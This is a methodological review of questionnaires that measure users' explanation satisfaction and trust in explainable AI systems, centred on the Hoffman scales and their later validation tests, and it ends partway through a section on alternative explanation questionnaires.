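# Explanation satisfaction and trust ratings for explainable AI: which Likert format to use, and whether to ask before or after use

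## What do explanation satisfaction and trust ratings measure?

Explainable AI (XAI) systems give users an account of how they work or why they produced an output. Researchers who build these systems often study whether the explanations help by giving users short questionnaires about how satisfying an explanation was and how much they trust the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers a questionnaire for each purpose, with advice on when to give the trust questionnaire and how to lay out its answer options.

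### A loan decision and four moments to ask

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) collected such ratings in a loan-approval experiment. Participants first answered questions about themselves and their knowledge of AI, then made lending decisions with an AI system's help, in 15 scenarios for each of two systems. Some got no explanation of the AI's output, while others got a basic, contextual or interactive one. After the scenarios, they filled in questionnaires about their trust and about the explanations, with ratings from 1 to 5. Average trust ranged from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones.

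That 4.22 comes from people who had read explanations and worked through a series of cases. If the researchers had asked earlier, the answers would have been based on less of that experience, or on something else.

| Moment | What a person can base a rating on |
|---|---|
| Before seeing anything | General views about AI, and whatever others have told them about the system |
| After the explanation, before the first case | Those general views, plus the explanation |
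| During use, between cases | The cases so far, including any errors the person noticed |
| After use | The whole run of cases and explanations |

Ratings at the first two moments are pre-use, because the person has not yet worked with the system, and ratings at the last are post-use. People can rate their trust at all four moments, but they can rate their satisfaction with an explanation only after reading it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, consider all four reasonable times to assess trust, because trust changes during an interaction and also depends on things outside it. Which moment to choose depends on whether the researcher is interested in trust in one decision, in one system or in AI generally.

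### Good explanations and satisfied users

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish explanation goodness from explanation satisfaction. Explanation goodness is a judgement of an explanation's qualities, such as clarity and precision, apart from any user's situation. Independent researchers, ideally none of whom built the system, make this judgement using a yes-or-no checklist. Explanation satisfaction is how far users feel that they sufficiently understand the system explained to them. The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), added the word "sufficiently", so the definition does not require users to feel that they understand everything.

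The checklist and the satisfaction questionnaire cover almost the same attributes, and the checklist also includes whether the explanation is satisfying. The difference is that a user judges satisfaction in relation to a task and after doing it, while a researcher can judge goodness at any time and without a task in mind (Dodge and Burnett, 2020, *Position*).

An explanation can therefore score well on goodness and badly on satisfaction. Suppose the loan system accounts for a refusal with a correct and complete list of forty variables and their weights. An independent judge might rate the list as good on every criterion. A loan officer whose applicant wants to know what to change before reapplying would get little from it, and would disagree that it was useful to their goals. Dodge and Burnett give a starker example, in which a scientist explains quantum computing well to another scientist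 and then repeats the same words to a child. Something similar may have happened in a real medical setting in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), where experts' ratings of plausibility, comprehensibility and completeness were inconsistent with their reluctance to use an AI-generated explanation when explaining a case to a colleague. The same experts made both judgements, though, so this only resembles the gap between goodness and satisfaction.

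Satisfaction also depends on which cases a user sees. Dodge and Burnett describe a system that predicted reoffending and justified each prediction by counting similar people in its training data. For one person predicted to reoffend, 93 of 151 similar people had done so, which sounds fairly convincing. For another person with the same prediction, only 2 of 8 had, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. A participant who saw only the first case would not have known about this problem when rating the explanations.

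Researchers worry more about the opposite mismatch, in which a user is satisfied with a poor explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. One group got informative explanations ("This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later"). Another got empty explanations, which gave little reason beyond the best age being best, and a third got none. On a later test without help, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the group with empty explanations and 2.87 for the group with none. Yet the two groups that had read explanations rated their satisfaction with the AI agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

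The result is striking but narrow, because two of the three statements behind that satisfaction score were about enjoyment ("I enjoyed the AI agent"), not a feeling of understanding. Three other statements, on whether the explanations had helped, come closer to explanation satisfaction, but the study could not establish either that the groups differed on these or that they were equivalent. People who did better on the test did rate these statements higher (a correlation of −0.32 with error), but they had already seen their errors and bonus payments when they answered. A satisfaction rating records a feeling, and *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges in a bracketed remark that people may say an explanation satisfied them when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

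### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Visser and colleagues draw on a definition of trust by the automation researchers Lee and See. They define it as a user's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. An experiment can easily lack this risk of harm. A participant recruited online usually loses nothing from a bad loan decision, but a bank officer may have to answer for one.

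Trustworthiness is whatever about a system justifies trusting it, such as its accuracy. Reliance is what users do with the system's output, such as following or rejecting its advice. In the loan experiment, the system's error rate bears on its trustworthiness, the 4.22 measures trust, and the log of decisions shows reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust, which is an attitude, and observation to measuring reliance, which is a behaviour. It warns that XAI researchers risk confusing the two.

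Trust ratings only partly predict how people behave. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour.

Ratings sometimes seem not to match behaviour. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to decide, with advice from an AI, whether to accept or reject code changes. Each person worked with three levels of explanation and completed most of the Hoffman trust scale after three cases at each level.

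| Explanation | Mean trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.99 | 77% |
| Moderate | 3.77 | 89% |
| None | 3.41 | 67% |

Participants reported the most trust in the version with full explanations but agreed most with the version with moderate ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives people more to object to. But neither difference between full and moderate explanations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so this is only weak evidence that trust and agreement peak at different levels of detail.

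A higher trust rating does not necessarily mean a better result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Suppose the loan system is right on 12 of 15 applications. A participant who always follows it gets 12 right. One who follows the correct advice and overrides the three mistakes gets all 15 right, but may well report less trust because they noticed those mistakes.

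Explanations do not reliably help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an earlier study of more than 1,500 people, by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when they were wrong. Choosing designs by their ratings can also mean rejecting ones that work. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier experiments found that making users deliberate can reduce over-reliance but lead to less favourable evaluations.

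Hoffman and colleagues want users to have both justified trust and justified mistrust, and they expect most people to hold a mixture of the two that varies with the task. Researchers can't tell from a trust score alone which part of the trust is justified. They also need to know how well the system performs.

### From answers to a score

A Likert item is a statement that people rate by choosing one of several ordered options. For example, the Hoffman trust scale includes "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable", with five options from "I agree strongly" to "I disagree strongly". The response format is the number, order and wording of the options.

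A Likert scale is a set of such items whose answers are combined into one score, usually by averaging. Someone who answers 5, 4, 4 and 3 to four items scores 4. Many papers also call the row of options a "Likert scale", so "a five-point Likert scale" may mean any number of items with five options each.

Internal consistency is how closely the items vary together. It is high if, for instance, people who find a system predictable also tend to find it reliable. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with *k* items,

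α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

When items rise and fall together, the total varies far more than the separate items do, so the fraction shrinks and alpha approaches 1. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.729 for a set of trust items, which it counts as adequate, and 0.684 for a set of distrust items. Alpha also rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.4 between items of similar spread, eight items give an alpha of about 0.84 and three items only about 0.67.

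A scale is valid if it measures what its makers intend. Three near-identical statements about enjoying an AI agent would have excellent internal consistency but would measure understanding poorly. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish face validity, where the items visibly refer to what is being measured, from construct validity, where they also fit an accepted theory of it and cover its different aspects. A trust scale containing only statements about a system's speed would have neither kind of validity.

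Factor analysis is a statistical method used to find groups of items whose answers vary together, on the assumption that each group reflects one underlying attitude, or factor. If answers to "I am confident in the tool" and "The tool is reliable" vary together while answers to "I am wary of the tool" vary independently, the analysis will suggest two factors, and a single average would hide the difference between them. Visser and colleagues favour treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a person can have a lot of both.

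### Where the two scales came from, and the advice that came with them

Both Hoffman scales grew out of a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme launched in May 2017 (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). DARPA defines an explainable system as one that can give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Eleven teams set out to build such systems. Another team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition with partners at MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University, studied the psychology of explanation and developed measures of whether the explanations worked.

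In that team's model, a good and satisfying explanation helps the user form an accurate picture of the system, which leads to better performance and appropriate trust. Satisfaction therefore comes before trust in the model. The team published its two scales in the 2018 preprint and again in the 2023 journal article, with small changes to the satisfaction items.

In the preprint, Hoffman and colleagues recommend giving the trust scale after a period of use, rather than when someone has read an explanation but not yet tried the system. Their reason is that the scale "assumes that the participant has had considerable experience using the XAI system". The journal article does not repeat the quoted statement in its discussion of trust but, like the preprint, suggests measuring trust repeatedly. Both versions also describe the satisfaction scale as being for people who have already worked with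 the system.

The other piece of advice is to use the same format for both scales. Hoffman and colleagues took most of their trust items from an older questionnaire with a different answer layout and recast them in the five-point agreement format of the satisfaction scale. They wrote that a consistent format would "presumably" make the rating tasks easier for participants. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, however, paired the five-option satisfaction scale with a different trust questionnaire that had seven options.

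Each piece of advice rests on an assumption that evidence could disprove. The first assumption is that it is too early to ask for a trust rating when someone has only read an explanation, but that rating might be a sound measure of something else, such as expectation. The second is that using the same format for two questionnaires makes them easier to answer without making the answers more similar than the underlying attitudes.

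## What do the Hoffman satisfaction and trust scales ask, and how were they first tested?

The satisfaction scale consists of statements about an explanation, and the trust scale consists of statements about the tool behind it. Both use the same five answer options, scored from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

### The satisfaction items

Hoffman and colleagues searched the psychological literature for qualities that make explanations satisfying, such as completeness, sufficient detail and usefulness, and wrote statements based on them. The satisfaction scale has eight items in the 2018 preprint and seven in the 2023 article, *Measures for explainable AI*.

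| Item | The user agrees or disagrees that the explanation... | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lets them understand how the tool works | "understand" became "know" |
| 2 | is satisfying | Same |
| 3 | has sufficient detail | Same |
| 4 | seems complete | Same |
| 5 | tells them how to use the tool | Same |
| 6 | is useful to their goals | Same |
| 7 | shows them how accurate the tool is | Same |
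| 8 | lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to | Dropped |

The first six items all mention how the tool works, but many XAI systems explain something narrower, such as the reason for refusing one loan. Elsewhere in the preprint, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a "global" understanding of a system from a "local" understanding of one decision. A loan officer may be satisfied with a clear reason for one refusal and still not know how the system works, and it is unclear from the items whether to rate the reason or the understanding of the system.

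Items 5 and 7 are about information that many explanations are not meant to include. "Refused because of low income" does not show how often the system is wrong, so a user could find it satisfying and still disagree with item 7. A low total can therefore reflect what the explanation covered, so it helps to report the average for each item as well as the total.

Agreement with any item on the satisfaction scale counts as more satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues also tried an item on whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, where agreement would have counted as less, but they dropped it because many of the experts who reviewed the items found it confusing. Without such an item, someone who agrees with everything out of habit gets the same score as someone who is satisfied.

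### The trust items and their sources

The trust scale is a compilation. *Measures for explainable AI* describes the method as taking existing scales apart and "cherry-picking" the suitable items.

Five of the eight items come from Cahour and Forzy (2009), *Does projection into use improve trust and exploration?*, in which nine drivers rated their trust in a cruise control system they were using for the first time. Another comes from the Jian scale, a twelve-item questionnaire on trust in automation that first appeared in a technical report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. The last two come from Schaefer's 2013 questionnaire on trust in robots and Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire on trust in computer decision aids.

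| Item | The user agrees or disagrees that... | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | they are confident in the tool and feel that it works well | Cahour and Forzy |
| 2 | its outputs are very predictable | Cahour and Forzy |
| 3 | it is very reliable, and they can count on it to be correct all the time | Cahour and Forzy |
| 4 | they feel safe that they will get the right answers when they rely on it | Cahour and Forzy |
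| 5 | it is efficient in that it works very quickly | Cahour and Forzy |
| 6 | they are wary of it | Jian and colleagues |
| 7 | it can perform the task better than a novice human | Schaefer |
| 8 | they like using it for decision making | Madsen and Gregor |

Items 1 and 3 each contain two statements but allow only one answer. A user can easily agree with one statement in item 3 but not the other. For example, two users of the loan system that is right on 12 of 15 applications might both think it fairly reliable and know that it makes mistakes, yet one might answer 4 based on the first statement and the other 2 based on the second.

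The words "all the time" are also a problem. A user who noticed the system's three mistakes should disagree that it is always correct, while one who missed them can agree, so a high score on this item is a poor target for explanation designers.

Some items also changed meaning when Hoffman and colleagues adapted them. The cruise control questionnaire included an item on whether the tool was efficient at what it does, but the XAI version defines efficiency as speed. A loan system that instantly refused every applicant would score full marks for speed and predictability, but nobody should trust it. In Schaefer's original item, people estimated how much of the time a robot would outperform a novice. Answers to the new version depend partly on what the user thinks of novices. The liking item comes from a group that Madsen and Gregor labelled "personal attachment". Hoffman and colleagues questioned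 that label and suggested "liking" instead, but people can trust a tool they do not enjoy using.

The trust scale's eight items measure trust in the tool. None of them mentions explanations, although *Measures for explainable AI* describes the scale as focused on users' trust in machine-generated explanations. A researcher who wants to know whether users trust the explanations themselves would have to write different items.

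### Scoring a response sheet

Suppose a loan officer answers the eight trust items with 4, 3, 2, 4, 5, 2, 4 and 4. A higher number means more trust on every item except item 6, where it means the officer is more wary. To reverse item 6, a researcher subtracts the answer from 6, which turns the 2 into a 4. The answers then add up to 30, for a mean of 30 / 8 = 3.75. If the researcher forgets to reverse item 6, the sum is 28 and the mean is 3.5.

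The mistake is easy to make because the preprint gives item 6 the same numbered options as the other items, with no instruction to reverse its score. The appendix to *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) marks the item as reverse scored.

Forgetting to reverse-score the item moves scores towards the middle. Someone who trusts the tool completely would drop from 5.0 to 4.5, and someone who distrusts it completely would rise from 1.0 to 1.5. A real difference between two groups can shrink by as much as a quarter.

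Researchers also differ in whether they report totals or means. Warren and colleagues added up the answers, and one of their groups averaged 27.83 on the eight-item version of the satisfaction scale, or 3.48 per item. The same level of agreement on the seven-item version would total only about 24.4, so totals from the two versions are not comparable. Means are easier to compare, although the two versions still cover slightly different items.

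### Did experts think the satisfaction items were the right ones?

Before settling on the satisfaction items, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers to rate nine candidate items as essential for measuring explanation satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Fifteen of the raters described themselves as computer scientists and only three as psychologists.

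Hoffman and colleagues summarised the ratings with the content validity ratio, which the psychologist Lawshe proposed in 1975. For each item,

CVR = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2),

where *N* is the number of raters and *n*ₑ is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is −1 if nobody does, 0 if half do and +1 if everyone does.

However, Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" ratings as well as "essential" ones, which can turn a negative score into a positive one. If 10 of the 35 raters called an item essential, 16 called it useful and 9 called it unnecessary, Lawshe's formula would give (10 − 17.5) / 17.5 = −0.43, which would count against the item. Adding the "useful" ratings would give (26 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.49, which would look like solid support.

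The published ratios range from 0.43, for raters with doctorates, to 0.60, for computer scientists. With "useful" ratings included, this means that about 72% to 80% of ratings were favourable and the rest were "not necessary". Raters who picked among the three options at random would choose a favourable one two-thirds of the time, for a ratio of about 0.33. The published ratios are higher than that, but much closer to chance than the same ratios would be under Lawshe's rule.

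Hoffman and colleagues also compared their ratios with the wrong threshold. They wrote that the average ratio should be at least 0.50, citing Ayre and Scally (2014), *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*. But Ayre and Scally's threshold depends on the number of raters, and is 0.314 for a panel of 35 and 0.600 for a panel of 15. The overall panel therefore needed a lower ratio than Hoffman and colleagues thought. This does little to support their results, because the thresholds assume that only "essential" ratings count and are meant for one item at a time. The published ratios are averages across items for different groups of raters, so they cannot show which items the panel thought essential.

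Most raters thought the items were at least useful, which is a fair reason to include them in a first version of the scale.

### Could the scale tell good explanations from bad ones?

Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether people gave higher satisfaction ratings to better explanations. The topics were how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. A small group of experts wrote good explanations of each, and the researchers wrote bad ones, which were sparse or contained irrelevant details and errors. One bad explanation was that phones give good directions because "they have really accurate maps on them". Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute rated the explanations.

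The good explanations had a mean total of 42.75, compared with 30.00 for the bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues called the difference marginally significant but large, and concluded that the scale was valid.

Some of the figures in the preprint cannot be right as printed, including one from an earlier check of internal consistency.

| Printed figure | Problem | A reading that would fit |
|---|---|---|
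| F(1,6) = .455, with p below .08 | An F of .455 gives a p of about .5 | F = 4.55 |
| Mean total of 42.75 | Eight five-point items can total 40 at most | Nine items, with a maximum of 45 |
| Average inter-item correlation of 0.71, with an alpha of 0.86 | Eight items with that correlation would have an alpha of about 0.95 | An average inter-item correlation of about 0.43 |

The first is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point. F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Two groups of four people with the printed means and standard deviations give an F of exactly 4.55 and a p just under .08. This also suggests that only four people rated each version. That p is above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

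The mean of 42.75 is harder to explain. The volunteers may have used the nine candidate items, including the confusing one about irrelevant details. If so, the scale tested was slightly different from the one Hoffman and colleagues published.

The third inconsistency follows from the formula for alpha. For *k* items of similar spread with an average correlation of *r* between them,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

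With eight items, an *r* of 0.71 gives an alpha of 5.68 / 5.97, or about 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 needs an *r* of only about 0.43. The preprint also reports correlations of 0.41 to 0.76 between single items and the total, which fit the lower *r* better. The 0.71 may be a mislabeled item-total correlation, because if alpha is 0.86, the average correlation between an item and the total that includes it should be about 0.71.

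These inconsistencies are reporting errors and do not show that the scale fails. An alpha of 0.86 would still be good, but Hoffman and colleagues do not say whose answers it came from. If it came from the 35 experts at the meeting, it describes how consistently they judged the items to be essential, not how consistently users rate their satisfaction.

The design of the good-or-bad test is a bigger limitation. With four people in each group, one unusual rater can change the result. The good and bad explanations were also easy to tell apart, because the bad ones included false statements. Even so, the bad explanations averaged 3.3 per item if the scale had nine items, or 3.8 if it had eight, both on the satisfied side of neutral. Their ratings also varied much more (a standard deviation of 11.46, compared with 3.40 for the good ones), so some raters may have been quite happy with them. Nobody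 in the test had worked with an AI system, although the scale is meant for people who have.

Hoffman and colleagues called this a test of discriminant validity, but psychologists usually call it a known-groups comparison, which checks whether two groups that should differ have different scores. Discriminant validity normally means that a scale does not correlate too closely with measures of other things. An obvious test for the satisfaction scale would be whether its ratings correlate too closely with trust ratings, but the preprint does not include one.

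A later experiment by Warren and colleagues gives better evidence that satisfaction scores can differ between kinds of explanation. They had 127 people predict whether an app would classify drinkers as over the legal limit for driving. One group read counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the result (for example, John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 5). Another group read causal explanations ("John was over the limit because he drank 5 units"), and a control group read only the result.

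| Group | Satisfaction (mean per item) | Trust (mean per item) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 3.48 | 3.27 | 63.6% |
| Result only | 3.23 | 2.89 | 59.0% |
| Causal | 2.85 | 2.53 | 61.4% |

The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied than the causal group, and more trusting, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the app's decisions. The scale detected a difference in how people felt about the two kinds of explanation, as intended, but the more satisfying kind was not clearly more informative.

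Participants in the control group had read no reasons, but they still rated their satisfaction with "the explanation" slightly above neutral. A mean a little above 3 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation satisfied anyone, unless the study has a comparison group.

### The trust scale's borrowed reliability

Hoffman and colleagues did not report any comparable tests of the trust scale. They inferred that it was reliable from its resemblance to older questionnaires. They argued that most of its items overlap with the Jian scale, which they described as "shown empirically to be highly reliable". They also said its items are similar in meaning to those in Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, which had an alpha of 0.94. They assumed that the trust scale had content validity because its items overlap with those of most existing scales.

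The argument from the Jian scale does not work, because Jian and colleagues had not tested the reliability of their questionnaire. They began with 138 words that might relate to trust and had seven graduate students of linguistics or English sort them. Next, 120 people rated how closely a revised list of words related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of every pair among 30 of the words (435 pairs). Jian and colleagues checked the reliability of these similarity ratings and found that the averages had nearly stopped changing by the time ten people had rated each of three kinds of trust.

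Jian and colleagues then grouped similar words and wrote one statement for each group. The item that Hoffman and colleagues borrowed, "I am wary of the system", came from a group of just one word, "beware". The 1998 report calls the scale "proposed" and discusses what it might be useful for "once validated".

*Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, found no measure of reliability or validity in the 2000 journal version either. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements as questionnaire items. The database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, also lists no measure of reliability for Schaefer's questionnaire in its entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), though it does list a test of validity.

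The Hoffman trust scale also overlaps less with the Jian scale than Hoffman and colleagues suggest. At most four of its eight items have a counterpart in the Jian scale: those on confidence, wariness, reliability and, loosely, feeling safe. The Jian scale has no items on predictability, speed, outperforming a novice or liking to use the system.

Madsen and Gregor's alpha of 0.94 is better evidence, because it comes from answers to a questionnaire. But their questionnaire has 25 items, and alpha rises with the number of items. If the 0.94 covers all 25, eight typical items from the same questionnaire would have an alpha of about 0.83. Hoffman and colleagues took only one of the 25 items.

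Internal consistency depends on how people answer a particular set of items, so a new set needs its own test even if every item came from a reliable questionnaire. The 2018 argument therefore gave little reason to think the trust scale was reliable, though it may well be, and later studies tested this directly.

### What changed between 2018 and 2023

The eight trust items stayed the same. In between, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published a separate preprint, *Measuring Trust in the XAI Context* (2021).

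Hoffman and colleagues dropped the satisfaction scale's item on judging when to trust the tool, and gave no reason. The scale now overlaps less with the trust scale, which helps researchers study how satisfaction and trust are related. But the item was the only one in either scale about knowing when not to trust the tool, which is one of their main goals for explanations. The 2023 article still lists trustworthiness among the attributes behind the satisfaction scale, although no item now covers it.

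The other change to the items, from "understand" to "know", left none of them containing the word "understand", even though the article defines explanation satisfaction as a feeling of sufficient understanding.

The supporting evidence changed more than the items did. The 2023 description of the satisfaction scale omits the expert ratings, the alpha and the comparison of good and bad explanations. For the trust scale, the article no longer uses overlap with the Jian scale as proof of reliability. Instead, it says the cruise control questionnaire "has been shown to be reliable", but Cahour and Forzy's study had only nine drivers, far too few to estimate reliability precisely.

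The preprint and the article also describe the scoring differently. In the preprint, "I agree strongly" is worth 5 on both scales. The article lists the options in the same order for both scales, starting with "I agree strongly", but numbers them from 5 to 1 for trust and from 1 to 5 for satisfaction. Read literally, that gives the most satisfied users the lowest satisfaction scores. This is probably a slip, and researchers should score strong agreement as 5 on both scales. They should also state which version of the satisfaction scale they used, so that readers can tell whether a total is out of 40 or 35.

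## How have these and rival questionnaires fared in later tests?

Later studies mostly support the XAI trust scale. The satisfaction scale seems to have had no comparable independent test. Researchers have most closely examined the Jian scale, the most common trust questionnaire in AI research, and still disagree about whether it should give one score or two.

### The XAI trust scale as a single score

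Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann published the first test of the XAI trust scale in 2023, with people who had used an AI to help them value real estate. They found that the scale had good quality once they removed the item on being wary of the tool. That item is the only one where agreement means less trust, and it did not fit well with the other seven.

Some people may have missed that the item was reverse-worded. But people may also be wary of a system they trust. A loan officer who has seen the system make three mistakes in 15 cases could reasonably trust it and still watch for a fourth. If so, removing the item makes the score more consistent but loses the scale's only question about caution.

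Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They showed each of 1,485 people in the United States two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. For each person, one system worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. Participants filled in the questionnaires after each video, which gave 2,970 sets of responses.

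Scharowski and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, researchers state in advance which items reflect which attitude, and check how closely the correlations that this model implies match the ones in the answers. Two common measures of fit are:

- **RMSEA**, which measures the mismatch, with an allowance for how complex the model is. Zero is perfect, and Scharowski and colleagues wanted less than .06.
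- **CFI**, which measures how much better the model does than one in which the items are unrelated. One is perfect, and they wanted at least .95.

The first version of the study reports an RMSEA of .073, a CFI of .986 and an alpha of .95 for the XAI trust scale with a single factor. (The 2025 version moves these results to its supplement.) The RMSEA narrowly misses the target, but the other two figures are excellent. These results are far better evidence than the 2018 argument that the scale resembles older questionnaires, and they support averaging the items into one trust score.

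### One Jian score or two?

The Jian scale has five items on distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven on trust, such as "I can trust the system". People rate each item on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two correlated at about −.95 in their data. Researchers who follow them reverse-score the distrust items and average all twelve.

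In the video study, the correlation between trust and distrust was only −.70, and a model with a single factor fitted badly.

| Model of the Jian scale | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | .157 | .887 |
| Two factors, trust and distrust | .103 | .952 |
| Target | Below .06 | At least .95 |

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should report two separate averages and never combine them. There is a strong case against one factor but a weaker one for exactly two, because the two-factor model's RMSEA is still well above the target. In the first version, they also dropped the items on wariness and familiarity, but the RMSEA was still too high at .110, with a CFI of .961.

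Separate trust and distrust scores can distinguish users who have the same overall score. Suppose one loan officer has barely looked at the system and rates everything low, averaging 2 for trust and 2 for distrust. Another has used it for months, relies on it for simple applications and has caught it making bad mistakes on complicated ones, and averages 5 for trust and 6.2 for distrust. With the distrust items reversed, both officers get an overall score of 3.67. The first needs more information about the system, while the second may already have a good idea of when to use it.

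People can both trust and distrust a system because it can be good at one thing and bad at another. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, give the example of someone who trusts a language model to write an email but distrusts it to play chess. They also acknowledge that the second factor may be an artefact. All the distrust items are negative statements, and if some people misread them or answer carelessly, these items will form their own factor even if trust and distrust are really one attitude.

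The video study tried to make progress on this by comparing both scores with people's emotions.

| | Trust score | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | .41 | −.17 |
| Negative feelings | −.32 | .46 |

The emotion ratings do not show whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two columns should have the same numbers with opposite signs. Scharowski and colleagues take the differences as support for two attitudes, but people who tend to choose high numbers on any questionnaire would produce the same pattern. Their habit would raise every correlation in the table, making the positive ones larger and moving the negative ones towards zero.

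Another reason not to combine the trust and distrust scores is that they are less closely related than the −.70 correlation suggests. That figure pools answers about systems that worked and systems that failed, and people trust working systems more and distrust them less. This difference between systems accounts for about 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. These figures imply a correlation of only about −.47 among people judging equally good systems. A single average would hide this weaker relationship, whether it arises because people hold both attitudes or because they misread some items.

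Pooling ratings of good and bad systems also raises alpha, since a person who has just seen a chatbot fail will give low ratings on every trust item. The seven Jian trust items had an alpha of .94. If the amount of random error was the same for good and bad systems, the alpha for people judging equally good systems would be about 1 − .06/.55, or .89, which is still good. Pooling probably also raised the XAI trust scale's alpha of .95, but a similar reduction would leave that scale reliable enough for comparing groups.

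The XAI trust scale cannot provide a separate distrust score because it has only one item on wariness, which researchers may drop. A low score could mean that someone distrusts the tool or just that they have no reason yet to trust it.

### The three-item version

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a single Jian score. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read a short description of an AI system that had performed well or badly, or had treated the user fairly or unfairly. One described an AI assistant that had recommended a phone plan with poor reception. Trust was much higher for the better system in every comparison. A medical diagnosis app, for example, averaged 4.66 when it performed well and 2.66 when it performed badly.

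McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but still averaged all twelve items, partly because the alpha of .94 suggested that the items measure something similar. This is not a good reason, because a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if it measures two things. For example, alpha would still be .94 if the items correlated at .70 with others in their own group and, after reversal, at only .45 with items in the other group.

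The wariness item was a problem here too. In the first study it was related to both factors, slightly more to trust (.48) than to distrust (.40), but in the second study it fitted better with distrust.

Twelve items are a lot to answer repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues selected three for a short form:

- I am confident in the AI assistant.
- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

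They compared the short form with the full scale in two more studies, of 182 and 180 people, with about half the participants getting each version. The short form distinguished good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale. When an assistant's performance varied, the short form averaged 5.22 for the good version and 2.66 for the bad one, compared with 5.05 and 3.45 on the full scale.

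The short form's alpha was .97, which for three items implies an average correlation of about .92 between them. People treated the three statements as nearly the same. That is fine for tracking general trust over time, but the short form doesn't ask about distrust or whether the system acts in the user's interest, so a researcher who wants to know why trust fell would need more items.

### Newer scales for AI advice

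The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice scale (TAIGHA) is one of several newer questionnaires specific to AI. It measures trust and distrust separately, with ten items or a four-item short form. Its developers tested it on 385 adults in the United Kingdom who received AI advice about symptoms in a scenario. The two-factor model fitted well (RMSEA = .07, CFI = .98), and scores correlated with those on the Jian scale at about .67 in absolute value. The two questionnaires therefore measure related attitudes, but a person's score on one only roughly predicts their score on the other.

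*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents PT-LLM-8, a short questionnaire on large language models. In its test, 752 people rated the model they mainly used. Unlike people who watch a video, they had real experience to draw on, but the sample probably missed people who had given up on a model. The questionnaire measures perceived trustworthiness, a belief about the system's qualities. Someone can believe that a model is usually accurate and still not feel able to trust it with a medical question.

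### Questionnaires about explanations

Researchers who want to evaluate explanations have at least three alternatives to the satisfaction scale.

The System Causability Scale, modelled on a popular usability questionnaire, has ten items with five-point agreement options. The items cover whether users understood the explanations in the context of their work, whether they needed help to do so, and whether the explanations arrived in good time. Its developers presented the scale as a proposal with an illustration rather than a large validation study.

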